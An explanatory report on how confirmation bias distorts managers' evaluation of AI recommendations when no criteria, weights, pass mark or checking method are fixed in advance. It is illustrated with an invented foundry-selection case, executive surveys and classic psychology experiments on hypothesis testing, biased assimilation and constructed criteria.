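# Confirmation bias when organizations judge AI recommendations without a standard set in advance

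## What does it mean to judge an AI recommendation without a pre-defined standard?

Confirmation bias, which psychologists have documented in experiments since the 1960s, is the tendency to seek, weigh or recall evidence in ways that favor what one already believes or wants. It becomes a problem for organizations when someone has to judge advice from artificial intelligence (AI). A manager may ask an AI system which applicant to interview or which loan to refuse, read the answer, and only then work out what a good answer would look like. By that point the manager usually has an opinion too, and the quickest test is whether the AI's answer agrees with it.

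Here, a recommendation is an AI output that proposes a decision, such as a diagnosis, a choice of supplier, or a risk score with an action attached. The reviewer is the person or group who decides whether to accept it. The reviewer's prior judgment is what they believed or wanted before seeing the recommendation.

### One purchase, three ways to judge the advice

In an invented example, a company that makes irrigation pumps needs cast-iron housings for next year, and two foundries, Alder and Birch, have bid for the contract. The purchasing director has bought from Alder for six years and would like to continue. The company's AI system compares the bids and recommends Birch.

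The director can judge this recommendation by checking the bids against criteria that the company wrote down before anyone ran the AI. Her liking for Alder then counts only where the criteria leave room for it. She may well find that the AI's recommendation was wrong.

She can also ask whether Birch is the foundry she would have picked. This takes seconds, and the question is reasonable because six years of dealing with Alder have taught her things that no bid contains. But if she uses it to test the advice, she will reject any advice that would change her decision, and the advice she accepts can only change how sure she feels. In a real case described in Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), the investment firm General Atlantic has given an AI called Ada a non-voting place on its investing committee, and Ada agrees with the human members 80 to 90% of the time. That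 rate measures how alike their judgments are, and it could be high either because they all judge well or because they make the same mistakes.

Or she can sign with Birch and count late deliveries and cracked housings for a year. The company ultimately cares about these results, but it gets them only after it has committed its money. It also gets them only for the foundry it chose, so if Birch has a bad year, the company won't know whether Alder would have had a worse one.

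### The parts of a standard

A pre-defined standard consists of criteria, their weights, a pass mark and a way of checking, all written down before the reviewer sees the output. Suppose the pump company had written a standard under which it scores each bid from 0 to 100 on price, on-time delivery and casting quality, and requires a weighted total of at least 75. Prices come from signed quotes, delivery scores from the shipping logs of three existing customers, and quality scores from tests on fifty sample castings.

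| Criterion | Weight | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50% | 60 | 90 |
| On-time delivery | 30% | 90 | 70 |
| Casting quality | 20% | 80 | 75 |
| Weighted total | | 73 | 81 |

Birch meets the standard and Alder does not, so the recommendation stands. Each part of the standard settles in advance a choice that the director could otherwise make after reading the AI's answer.

If the company never listed its criteria, she can cite any reason, such as that Alder is forty minutes away by road or that its sales staff pick up the phone. These may be good reasons. If so, the company should have listed them in advance, because without a list nobody can tell whether she would have raised them if the AI had chosen Alder.

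If the criteria are set but their weights are not, the same scores can support either foundry. With quality held at 20% and weight moved from price to delivery, the foundries tie at 77.8 when price counts for 34%, and Alder wins when price counts for less. A director who sincerely thinks delivery matters more than price can therefore choose weights that make her favorite win, without changing any scores.

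Without a pass mark, the company has not decided how good a bid must be. It can see from the ranking that Birch beats Alder, but it still has to decide whether Birch's 81 justifies the trouble of changing suppliers, whether Alder's 73 is close enough to continue the old contract, or whether to reject both bids and look for a third.

The method of checking is easy to forget because it looks like a detail. Without a set method, the director may take Alder's delivery score from memory and Birch's from the AI's summary. The two scores then measure different things, and Birch's comes from the output she is supposed to be judging.

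Writing the standard down also matters, because a director who has only a rough idea of what she wants cannot later compare it with the criteria she ended up using. The consultancy Deloitte advises organizations to define what evidence is fit for a decision, and how they will use it, before they turn to AI. It cites Spotify, where people first defined what makes a good podcast summary and the company then used those definitions for automated evaluation. Even looser safeguards seem uncommon. In the Capgemini Research Institute's survey of 500 top executives, 51% thought that systems to validate, explain and review AI-informed output would help them, and 25% of organizations had such systems. An organization with such a system may still lack a pre-defined standard, since its review procedure can leave the criteria to the reviewer.

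### After the output, or after the outcome

Post-hoc evaluation means judging an output by criteria chosen after seeing it. In the sense used here, the director chooses her criteria after reading the recommendation but before signing, while nobody yet knows how either foundry will perform. The term can also describe a review a year later, with the delivery record in front of her, which is open to other distortions. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how easily one could have foreseen it. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, so that choosing Birch looks careless if a flood closes the foundry, even though no one could have predicted the flood.

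Before the contract is signed, both the reviewer's prior judgment and the recommendation itself influence the evaluation, and the recommendation's influence can be large. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by the company executive Tony Bader, describes a procurement director who approves a choice from a ranked list of suppliers. The human signs, but the AI has already ordered the options, summarized the evidence and set the default. A director who chooses her criteria at this stage may take them from the summary, for example by judging on price because the summary opens with it. Post-hoc evaluation can therefore favor the AI's recommendation as well as the option the reviewer already preferred.

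### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when one has better evidence against it. It is easy to confuse with confirmation bias because both can lead a manager to approve what the AI proposed. In the supplier case, varying the AI's choice distinguishes the two. The table also includes aversion bias, a general distrust of AI that persists despite strong evidence that it performs well.

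| | The AI recommends Alder, the favorite | The AI recommends Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | The director accepts with little checking | She looks for faults and rejects it |
| Automation bias | She accepts with little checking | She accepts with little checking |
| Aversion bias | She disregards the AI and buys from Alder | She disregards the AI and buys from Alder |

When the AI names Alder, Alder gets the contract whichever bias is at work, so a company can't tell which bias it has by auditing only the purchases on which the AI and the director agreed. When the AI names Birch, confirmation bias leads the director to choose Alder, while automation bias leads her to choose Birch. Aversion and confirmation bias are harder to tell apart because they lead to the same purchase whichever supplier the AI names. But when the AI names Alder, a director with confirmation bias becomes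 more confident in Alder and can tell the board that the AI recommended it too, while an averse director gives the recommendation no weight.

The terms in this report come from Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance for clinicians last reviewed in 2023. In the guidance, "confirmation bias" means only uncritically accepting AI information that fits the clinician's intuition, while turning down contrary advice without due consideration is called "rejection bias". This report makes one change, using "confirmation bias" for both, because both protect the prior judgment.

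The medical guidance draws on interviews and earlier literature. It links automation bias to time pressure and inexperience with the task, while experts tend to keep some skepticism. If purchasing works the same way, the director with six years of experience with Alder is more likely to show confirmation bias than a buyer hired last week. Confirmation bias, unlike automation bias, requires a prior judgment, and the new buyer may not have a favorite to defend.

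How often a reviewer accepts the AI's advice is therefore a poor measure of either bias. Suppose the director accepts 90 of 100 recommendations. If the AI named her favorite in exactly those 90 cases, she refused every recommendation that contradicted her. If it named her favorite in only 40, she gave way at least 50 times. To tell which happened, the company needs a record of what she thought before she saw each output. Even that record would not prove bias. She may have refused Birch because she knew its furnace was failing, or given way 50 times because the advice was good. The bias consists of skipping checks, so it can be present even when the decision is correct.

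### How much managers use AI advice, and how far they trust it

Executives now commonly consult AI before making decisions, though how commonly depends on the decision. Deloitte's 2026 Global Human Capital Trends reports that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions. Deloitte ran the main survey with the research firm Oxford Economics, among more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders in 89 countries. "Support" can cover anything from tidying a memo to choosing a supplier. The Capgemini Research Institute surveyed 500 executives in August and September 2025 and found that only 17% actively used AI for strategic decisions, such as entering a market or buying a company. Active use meant that AI was standard practice at several stages of the decision. Capgemini's *In a shift from AI hype to AI realism* states that the executives worked at firms with annual revenue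 above $10 billion, so the figure may not apply to smaller companies.

In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of staff without managerial duties. Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, adds that 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, attributes this to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake.

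Using an output one doubts looks more like automation bias than confirmation bias, but the survey is not enough to confirm this. Charter left out people who do not use AI, who probably trust it less. Peck also points out that the survey measured stated trust, not whether executives follow the advice when a decision matters. High trust is not necessarily a mistake, since a manager whose judgment is worse than the AI's is right to rely on it.

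When AI contradicts their judgment, 1% of the executives in the Capgemini Research Institute's survey tend to follow it and 16% override it. Another 39% exchange reasoning with the AI to reach a better decision, 27% take the matter to their team, and 17% have the AI rerun the analysis or produce a new recommendation. Rerunning an analysis can be sensible, but it can also be a way to keep asking until the AI gives an answer the executive prefers. The question covered only contradiction, so the results don't show whether the same executives would rerun an analysis that agreed with them.

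In other surveys, executives appear far more willing to defer to AI. Shein (2025), in *Trust AI or Peers More for Advice?*, reported that 44% of executives surveyed by the software company SAP would trust generative AI to override a decision they had planned. Futurism described a survey of 200 British business leaders by the market research agency 3Gem, in which 140 said they second-guess their own ideas when AI disagrees. But leaders can second-guess an idea and still keep it, and SAP asked what executives would do, not what they had done. The gap between SAP's 44% and Capgemini's 1% is probably due as much to the wording of the questions as to the people asked. SAP also sells AI products, and Capgemini and Deloitte sell advice on adopting them.

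Deference to AI looks rare among workers in general. *No AI takeover* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 1,006 employed US adults by the résumé website Resume Now. When making a decision at work, 74% turn first to their own judgment, 23% to colleagues or managers, and 3% to AI. These results are compatible with Charter's, because Resume Now asked where people turn first and did not restrict its sample to AI users or single out managers. Workers who think first and then consult AI already have a judgment when they see its output, which is the condition for confirmation bias.

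The reasons people give for refusing AI advice are more relevant to standards. SAS, another software company, commissioned a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that their top reason for overriding an AI was that it had not sufficiently explained its answer, which they cited more than twice as often as the output being wrong. A poor explanation can be a good reason to refuse, but unless someone has decided beforehand how much explanation is enough, a reviewer can demand more of it from the recommendation for Birch than from the one for Alder. The survey does not show whether reviewers do this.

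Without a standard set in advance, managers' own reports of better decisions are also hard to interpret. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* uses a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. Among those using software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, 60% believed it had improved the quality of their decisions. Not all of that software is AI. The managers were also rating their own decisions, so a tool that mostly agreed with them could have been rated as highly as one that corrected their mistakes.

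## What is confirmation bias, and what did the experiments find?

Psychologists now use the term "confirmation bias" for several effects. People may choose tests that suit their guess, rate evidence they agree with too favorably, check it less, or misread new facts once they lean toward one option. Experiments can examine these effects more closely than surveys of executives can, because experimenters write the evidence and can show the same evidence to people who hope for different answers. Surveys cannot show whether a manager judged a contrary recommendation fairly, since nobody knows what a fair judgment would have been. None of the experiments below involved advice from an AI, and many of the participants were students.

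### Choosing what to test

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule, and asked them to discover it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Each student wrote down new sets of three numbers of their own choosing, with a reason for each set, and Wason said after each one whether it followed the rule. The students kept a written record, so they did not have to rely on memory, and Wason told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

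Suppose a student guesses that the numbers must go up in twos, when the actual rule is only that they must increase. She tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hears yes both times. Every set that goes up in twos also increases, so testing more of them will never reveal her mistake. Trying 6, 4, 2 won't reveal it either, because that set breaks both rules and she would already expect a no. To find her mistake, she has to try a set that breaks her rule but still gets a yes, such as 2, 4, 7.

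Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The six tried an average of eight sets before announcing, while the 22 averaged fewer than four. The six also tried many more sets that clashed with the reasons they had written down. Their ratio of clashing to fitting sets averaged 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the others. Eighteen of the 22 announced a rule that included the reason they had given for their first set.

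Hearing that they were wrong helped some participants. Of the 13 who made only one wrong announcement, ten got the rule right on their next attempt. Nine others announced at least two wrong rules. One of these nine, a 19-year-old in her first year, began with "add two each time". When Wason rejected that, she tested 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99 and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. After he rejected that, she tested 3, 10, 17 and 0, 3, 6 and announced that the gaps between the numbers are equal, which is practically the same rule in new words. She got the rule right on her fifth announcement, after 17 minutes. Wason compared such rewording to blaming a failed magic spell on its pronunciation.

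### When testing what one expects is sensible

Wason designed the task so that this habit would fail. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that it often works well elsewhere. They called it the positive test strategy, in which people test a hypothesis by examining cases where they expect to find the property of interest. This differs from avoiding bad news, because the answer can be no when they expect yes. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", a student who believed it was "going up in twos" and tried 1, 3, 5 would have learned immediately that she was wrong.

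Positive tests are especially useful when the property is rare. Suppose that 1,000 foundries could make the pump company's housings and 100 of them would deliver on time. The purchasing director uses a rule of thumb to pick 100 foundries, 60 of which would deliver on time. If she tries one of these 100, she has a 40% chance of finding an error in the rule, compared with 40 in 900, or about 4%, if she tries one of the others.

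Klayman and Ha derived the general relation. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property, and assume that the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as really have it. The error rate among its positive predictions is (1 − p)/p times the error rate among its negative ones. For the foundries, p is 10%, so the error rate is nine times as high among positive predictions. Whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property, a positive test is more likely than a negative test to find a mistake.

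Sometimes the tester also cares more about one kind of error. A personnel director who worries more about hiring someone incompetent than about passing over someone good should follow up on the people hired. With a dangerous infectious disease, missed cases matter more, so doctors should re-examine people who tested negative.

The strategy fails when the hypothesis is much narrower than the truth. Wason put his students in this position, because about one in six sets of three numbers from a large range is in increasing order, but only a tiny fraction go up in twos. In Klayman and Ha's business example, a manufacturer believes that television commercials are the way to sell its products, when any visual medium would do. Every commercial it runs will succeed, so it will never learn that magazine advertisements work too. If only prime-time commercials worked, the manufacturer's belief would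 be too broad, and running commercials would be the only way to find that out. The manufacturer usually has no way of knowing whether its belief is too narrow or too broad.

A manager who thinks an AI's advice is good only when it matches her own view can make the same mistake. She follows the advice that matches her view, it turns out well, and this seems to confirm her belief. Even if the AI's other advice is just as good, she can't learn that from these successes, however many she has.

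Klayman and Ha cite experiments that found positive testing in a variety of rule-discovery tasks. But presenting a task differently can change how people reason about it. In one version of Wason's task, the experimenters labeled each set DAX or MED instead of answering yes or no. Participants treated MED as a second rule to discover and tested examples of it, and they solved the problem much more often.

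### Rating mixed evidence

People can also evaluate evidence in a biased way after gathering it evenly. The three studies in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* found no sign that participants selected information to suit their preferred option before they chose. Participants said they looked for a balance of positive and negative information, but they evaluated what they found in favor of the option they already preferred.

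The best-known experiment on such evaluation is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states with and without the penalty, and the experimenters varied which method went with which finding. After reading the details and critics' objections, students rated how well each study was done, from −8 to 8.

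Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people recruited online in 2014. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

| | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 (24) | 1.5 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| Opponents, 1979 (24) | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Supporters, 2014 (50) | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.24 |
| Opponents, 2014 (68) | −0.56 | 2.25 | −2.81 |

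In every group, people had a higher opinion of the study that supported their view. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, and it has replicated well. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found a substantial effect in four studies that used essays on two controversial issues.

Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart, an effect known as attitude polarization. Later evidence supports this conclusion less well than their first. After reading both studies, supporters reported becoming more favorable to the death penalty, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points the other way. Guess and Coppock found the same pattern of self-reports, with larger shifts. But people may be poor judges of how far their own opinions have moved. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes measured before and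 after the reading has found polarization.

The original experiment also lacked a comparison group. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, and found that both supporters and opponents shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they received. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent.

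So people can mark a study down and still learn from it. This is only partly reassuring for an organization, because a reviewer who marks down an AI's analysis will usually reject the recommendation too, and anything she learned will affect only later decisions, if any.

After reading a card with only a study's results, the 1979 students on both sides reported moving toward whatever the study had found. Once they had read the methods and criticisms, supporters reported that even the study against deterrence had made them favor the death penalty more, by 0.7 points. In the replication, participants were already leaning toward their own side when they had seen only the results. The replication therefore gives little support to an idea the 1979 results might suggest, that detail gives people material for objections and a longer explanation from an AI could do the same.

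### Checking unwelcome results harder

Lord and colleagues thought that their students accepted agreeable evidence at face value and examined the rest critically. Ratings alone can't establish this, because a reader can give a study a low rating with or without examining it carefully. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published experiments that measured how closely people examined evidence. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert described two of these experiments in a newspaper article, which Decision Science News quotes in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

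In the first experiment, Ditto and Lopez told participants they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color, so everyone saw the same result, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The second group waited much longer before accepting it.

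In the second experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence from a stack of cards containing damning information about him, and could stop as soon as they had reached a firm conclusion. Participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept turning over more. Gilbert's account gives no waiting times or numbers of cards, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

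People in these experiments could show the bias without misreading anything, just by stopping their checks at different points. That is enough to distort decisions even when every check is honest. Suppose each check of a sound recommendation has a 20% chance of finding an apparent fault. If the purchasing director checks a sound recommendation for Alder once, she will wrongly reject it 20% of the time. If she gives a sound recommendation for Birch three independent checks, the chance that at least one finds an apparent fault is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An executive who has an AI rerun its analysis only when it contradicts her is adding checks in the same way.

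Extra checking can involve arguing against a claim as well as waiting. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) reported two experiments on affirmative action and gun control. They found that people produced counterarguments to arguments they disagreed with and uncritically accepted those that supported their views. However, unwelcome results are often surprising, and a surprising claim can deserve more checking than a familiar one.

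### Bending new information toward the leader

The students in the death penalty experiment held strong opinions, and the people with the test strips feared for their health. People with much less at stake, such as those comparing two backpacks, also tend to misread information once they start to prefer one option.

Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, gave people a reason to prefer one option and found that they then read new information as more favorable to it than it was. People who started with no preference began to favor one option as they learned about them all, and from then on they distorted new information in the same way. Psychologists had long known that people judge an option more favorably after choosing it. Russo, Meloy and Medvec (1998), in *Predecisional distortion of product information*, found that the distortion before a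 choice was roughly double the distortion after it. This earlier distortion appeared even when nobody had asked the participants to choose.

DeKay (2015), in *Predecisional Information Distortion*, reviews how researchers measure the effect. Participants learn about two options, such as apartments, one feature at a time. They rate how far each feature favors one apartment or the other, often on a nine-point scale, and state which apartment they currently prefer. A separate group rates the same features without having to choose an apartment. If that group rates a description of the kitchens as neutral, and participants leaning toward apartment A rate it one point in A's favor, the distortion is one point.

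In one of DeKay's own studies, some features were the same for both apartments, such as "tasteful, newly renovated interiors", and so gave no reason to choose either one. Participants still read these features as favoring the apartment they preferred at that point, and the size of this distortion helped predict which one they chose. Distortion during the choice also predicted errors in what they later remembered about the apartments, so a reviewer's memory of the evidence may not be a good check on how she interpreted it.

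Early information has more influence than it should. The first item puts one option ahead, people interpret the next item as favoring that option, and its lead grows. When experimenters give people the same facts in different orders, the share choosing an option typically shifts by 20 to 30 percentage points, and sometimes more. In *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006) presented the information favoring one option first and got people to choose it even though it was worse by their own standards.

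An AI recommendation could plausibly have this effect on a reviewer who has no favorite. She reads that the AI recommends Birch, starts to favor Birch, and then judges the delivery records that follow to be slightly better for Birch than they are. To an observer this would look like automation bias, but she would have read every page and could honestly say that the evidence persuaded her. The effect may not require two options, since *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) extended the research to people evaluating only one, and AI recommendations often present only one.

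DeKay's review covers distortion in medical, legal, employment and consumer decisions. Distortion affects precise numbers as well as vague descriptions, and it persists when experimenters pay people for accuracy. Physicians comparing two diagnoses underrated the trailing one but hardly overrated the leading one. In most other experiments, early information has extra influence on the final decision, but it did not in studies of physicians. DeKay suspects that this is because the researchers asked more questions about the later items. One procedure eliminated distortion by having participants study detailed descriptions of the options' attributes, and of the levels each attribute could take, before they began to choose.

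### Wanting a conclusion, or merely having one in mind

Psychologists disagree about how much of confirmation bias comes from motive. Some think people reason toward what they want to be true. Others think the bias is a by-product of how people ordinarily test ideas and fit facts together, even when they have no stake in the answer.

Kunda (1990) made the main argument that motives bias reasoning in *The case for motivated reasoning*. Kunda argues that people who want to be accurate put more effort into a problem and use the methods they think most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer use the methods they think most likely to produce it. The second group still needs a justification that seems reasonable, so they can't believe whatever they like. Motive should therefore bias judgment most where such justifications are easy to find, for instance where a reviewer can still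 adjust her criteria.

Motive explains little in some of the experiments. Wason's students had no reason to hope that the numbers went up in twos, and few people care deeply about a hypothetical apartment. DeKay attributes distortion to a drive for a consistent picture of the options and to automatic processes that combine information. Cash rewards did not remove the distortion, which also counts against motive, though a small payment might not outweigh a strong wish.

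The test strip is better evidence for motive, because both groups saw the same thing, which was good news for one and bad news for the other. But most people who feel well expect to be well, so the bad result was unexpected as well as unwelcome. The same problem affects the stack of cards, since someone who likes a student may also expect him to be clever. Wishes and expectations go together so often that experimenters have trouble varying one without the other. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) still treat how to distinguish motivated reasoning from other processes as an open question.

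If the director's bias comes from her loyalty to Alder, the pump company can avoid it by giving the decision to someone who has never dealt with either foundry. But if one or two facts in a foundry's favor are enough to bias how a person reads the rest, the newcomer will soon have a favorite too, and which foundry it is may depend on whose bid they read first.

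## How does judging without a standard turn into confirmation?

Most of the experiments described so far isolate one piece of the bias, but in a purchasing office the pieces could follow one another. The pump company's director leans toward Alder before she runs the AI, and the AI recommends Birch, mainly because Birch is cheaper. She has no written criteria, so she asks herself what matters in a foundry. Alder's strengths come to mind first, and they seem important. Because the recommendation looks wrong to her, she keeps checking it until she finds a fault. By the end she has good reasons and a documented fault, and she feels she has judged the advice on its merits.

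If the AI had recommended Alder, she might have thought of delivery first, glanced at the figures once and signed. She would have felt just as fair. Without a standard, she is free to decide what counts and when to stop looking, so she can confirm either recommendation without lying or ignoring evidence.

The director's initial leaning can come from what she expects rather than what she wants. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) examined how people judge research on child care when they believe home care is better for children but use day care, or expect to. An earlier experiment had found that such people followed their hopes and favored whichever research method made day care look just as good. Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed a much larger dataset from Ebersole's (2019) dissertation, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, and found instead that people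 rated the methods according to their beliefs, even when they hoped to be wrong. The team planned this analysis after the data were collected, so it is somewhat weaker evidence. But if the finding is right, a director who wants to get rid of Alder but expects Birch to be worse could still judge the AI's advice by that expectation.

### Changing what counts

Suppose the director scores the recommendation for Birch out of 10 on two criteria. It gets 8 on cost and 4 on reliability, and needs a weighted total of at least 6 to pass.

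| Weight on cost | Weight on reliability | Weighted total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 5.6 + 1.2 = 6.8 | Passes |
| 50% | 50% | 4.0 + 2.0 = 6.0 | Just passes |
| 30% | 70% | 2.4 + 2.8 = 5.2 | Fails |

As with the full bids earlier, the weights alone decide the result. Birch passes whenever cost gets at least half the weight.

A much smaller change can be enough. The two scores differ by 4, so moving 10 percentage points of weight from one criterion to the other changes the total by 0.4 (10% of 4). If a director would have put 55% of the weight on cost before reading the recommendation but puts 45% on it afterwards, the total falls from 6.2 to 5.8, and she rejects the recommendation instead of accepting it. Few people know their own priorities that precisely, so she probably wouldn't notice the change.

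Changing the weights can change the result only when an option scores well on some criteria and poorly on others. If Birch had scored 7 on both criteria, it would have passed under any weights, and with 5 on both it would always have failed. Advice is also most useful to a company when the scores are mixed, because choosing a foundry that is better on every criterion takes little analysis.

Criteria are constructed, in the sense used here, when someone adjusts their importance after seeing an option, to favor the one she prefers. To show that this happens, researchers have to know how much weight people gave the criteria beforehand. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 undergraduates to imagine that they were about to graduate and waiting for job offers. The students rated how desirable various job features would be, and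 how much weight they would give to the commute, the office, the salary and the vacation. After a few minutes on an unrelated task, they received two offers from department store chains.

| | Splendor | Bonnie's Best |
|---|---|---|
| Commute | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Office | Private | Cubicle |
| Salary | $39,400 | $40,800 |
| Vacation | Minimal | Better |

The researchers then gave the students a reason to prefer one job. For half of them, Splendor was in a fun part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial one, and for the other half the locations were swapped. Most students chose the job in the fun part of town, 92% of them when that job was Splendor and 72% when it was Bonnie's Best.

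A lively neighborhood is no reason to care more about having a private office, but when the students rated everything again, those who had chosen Splendor put more weight on the office and the commute than those who had chosen Bonnie's Best. The two groups had not differed reliably on either before they saw the offers. The two groups' weights for vacation also moved apart, but their weights for salary did not. Students also rated the features of the job they chose as more desirable than before, and those of the job they turned down as less desirable.

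People might do this only after choosing, to feel better about their decision, which would be harmless because the choice would already be made. Simon and colleagues tested this with another 80 students and the same two companies, but without the difference in location. They told the students to hold off deciding because a large corporation might buy one of the companies and cancel its new jobs. While they waited, the students rated the features and their importance before saying which company they leaned toward.

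The students who leaned toward Bonnie's Best had already shifted further toward it before they chose. On a scale that combines desirability and importance, where lower numbers favor Bonnie's Best, their average fell from −0.11 at the start to −0.23 while they were waiting and −0.27 after they chose. Those who leaned toward Splendor barely moved while they were waiting, from 0.07 to 0.08, and reached 0.11 after choosing. The weights alone gave a weaker result than in the first experiment. Only the weight on the commute clearly diverged between the groups, though the weight on the office came close. There is fair evidence, then, that people start to reshape their preferences before they commit, but less evidence that the weights in particular move that early.

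Simon and colleagues explain the shifts with a model called constraint satisfaction, in which judgments that support one another grow stronger together and weaken those that conflict with them, until all the judgments are consistent. A slight leaning toward Alder would make delivery seem more important, which would then strengthen the leaning. The ratings in the first experiment fit this account. A student's ratings of the different features did not tend to favor the same job before the offers, but they did to a moderate degree afterwards.

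Small changes to scores and weights can together change the result. Suppose the director would have put 60% on cost, which gives Birch 6.4. If she lowers that weight to 50%, Birch still passes with 6.0. If she keeps the weight but reads the delivery records too harshly and gives reliability 3.5 instead of 4, Birch passes with 6.2. If she does both, Birch gets 5.75 and fails.

### Checking until the answer is right

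The director can also reach the conclusion she expected through asymmetric scrutiny, checking unwelcome conclusions harder than welcome ones, as people did with Ditto and Lopez's test strips. The earlier example counted only the good recommendations that a reviewer rejects this way, but she also accepts bad ones.

Suppose each check is independent, catches a bad recommendation half the time, and wrongly finds fault with a good one 10% of the time. The director checks a welcome recommendation once and an unwelcome one up to four times, rejecting it as soon as she finds a fault. She then accepts 50% of the bad recommendations that are welcome and rejects about 34% of the good ones that are unwelcome, because a good recommendation passes all four checks only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time.

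The effect on her record is easier to see over many decisions. Suppose the AI gives her 200 welcome and 200 unwelcome recommendations, and exactly half of each kind are good.

| | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 welcome, one check each | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 140 |
| 200 unwelcome, up to four checks each | 66 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 72 |

She accepts almost twice as many of the welcome recommendations, although they are no better than the others. Her files would list faults in 128 of the unwelcome recommendations but only 60 of the welcome ones. If she used those files to judge the AI, she would conclude that it makes more mistakes when it disagrees with her.

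Of the recommendations she acted on, more than a third of the welcome ones are bad, compared with fewer than one in ten of the unwelcome ones that changed her mind. The company could discover this by comparing how the two groups of purchases turned out, but only if it had recorded which recommendations she welcomed.

Either one check or four can be reasonable, depending on the stakes. A company that could go bankrupt over a cracked housing may want four, even though it will lose a third of its good recommendations, while a company buying paper clips may want only one. If the director applied two checks to every recommendation, she would accept 81 of every 100 good ones and 25 of every 100 bad ones, whichever foundry the AI named.

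Two of the example's assumptions favor the argument. The first is that the checks are independent, which real checks seldom fully are. If the director reads the same shipping log four times, or asks the same AI to go over the same bids again, the later checks will mostly repeat the first result, and the gap between the two groups will shrink. The second is that unwelcome recommendations are no more likely to be bad than welcome ones, which may be false if the director's judgment is good.

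Constructed criteria and asymmetric scrutiny also reinforce each other. In the example, any fault is grounds for rejection, but someone has to decide whether a late delivery in March counts as a fault or as bad luck. A director who has come to see reliability as the main criterion will count it against Birch, but she can excuse the same thing in Alder's log by recalling that there was a storm.

### Redefining merit in hiring

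The best-known evidence for constructed criteria comes from hiring. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, reported three experiments, with 73, 112 and 117 participants. In the first, participants evaluated applicants for police chief. The experimenters varied whether the man or the woman had a background as a tough, streetwise officer or as a well-educated one with administrative skills. Participants then rated how important these qualities were for the job.

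Participants gave a quality more importance when the male applicant had it, but did not do the same for the female applicant. Their impressions of the applicants did not depend on gender in this way, so they saw a streetwise woman as no less streetwise than a man with the same file. In the supplier case, this would be like changing the weights while keeping the scores the same. Participants who considered themselves more objective showed more of this bias.

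The second experiment used a job that people associate with women, a professorship in women's studies, and the criteria shifted in favor of the female applicant. This result makes it harder to explain the first by something specific to police work or by a general belief that men are better qualified.

In the third experiment, some participants had to commit to how important the criteria for police chief were before they learned the applicant's gender. Men who had not made this commitment preferred the male applicant, but men who had made it showed no such preference.

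The third experiment matters most for the mechanism because fixing the criteria first changed the choice. This suggests that the shifting criteria in the first two experiments helped to produce the choice. If participants had picked their favorite for other reasons and adjusted the criteria afterwards only as an excuse, fixing the criteria would have removed the excuse without changing the choice. But rating the criteria first may simply have made people think harder about the job, which might have reduced the bias even if they had remained free to change their ratings.

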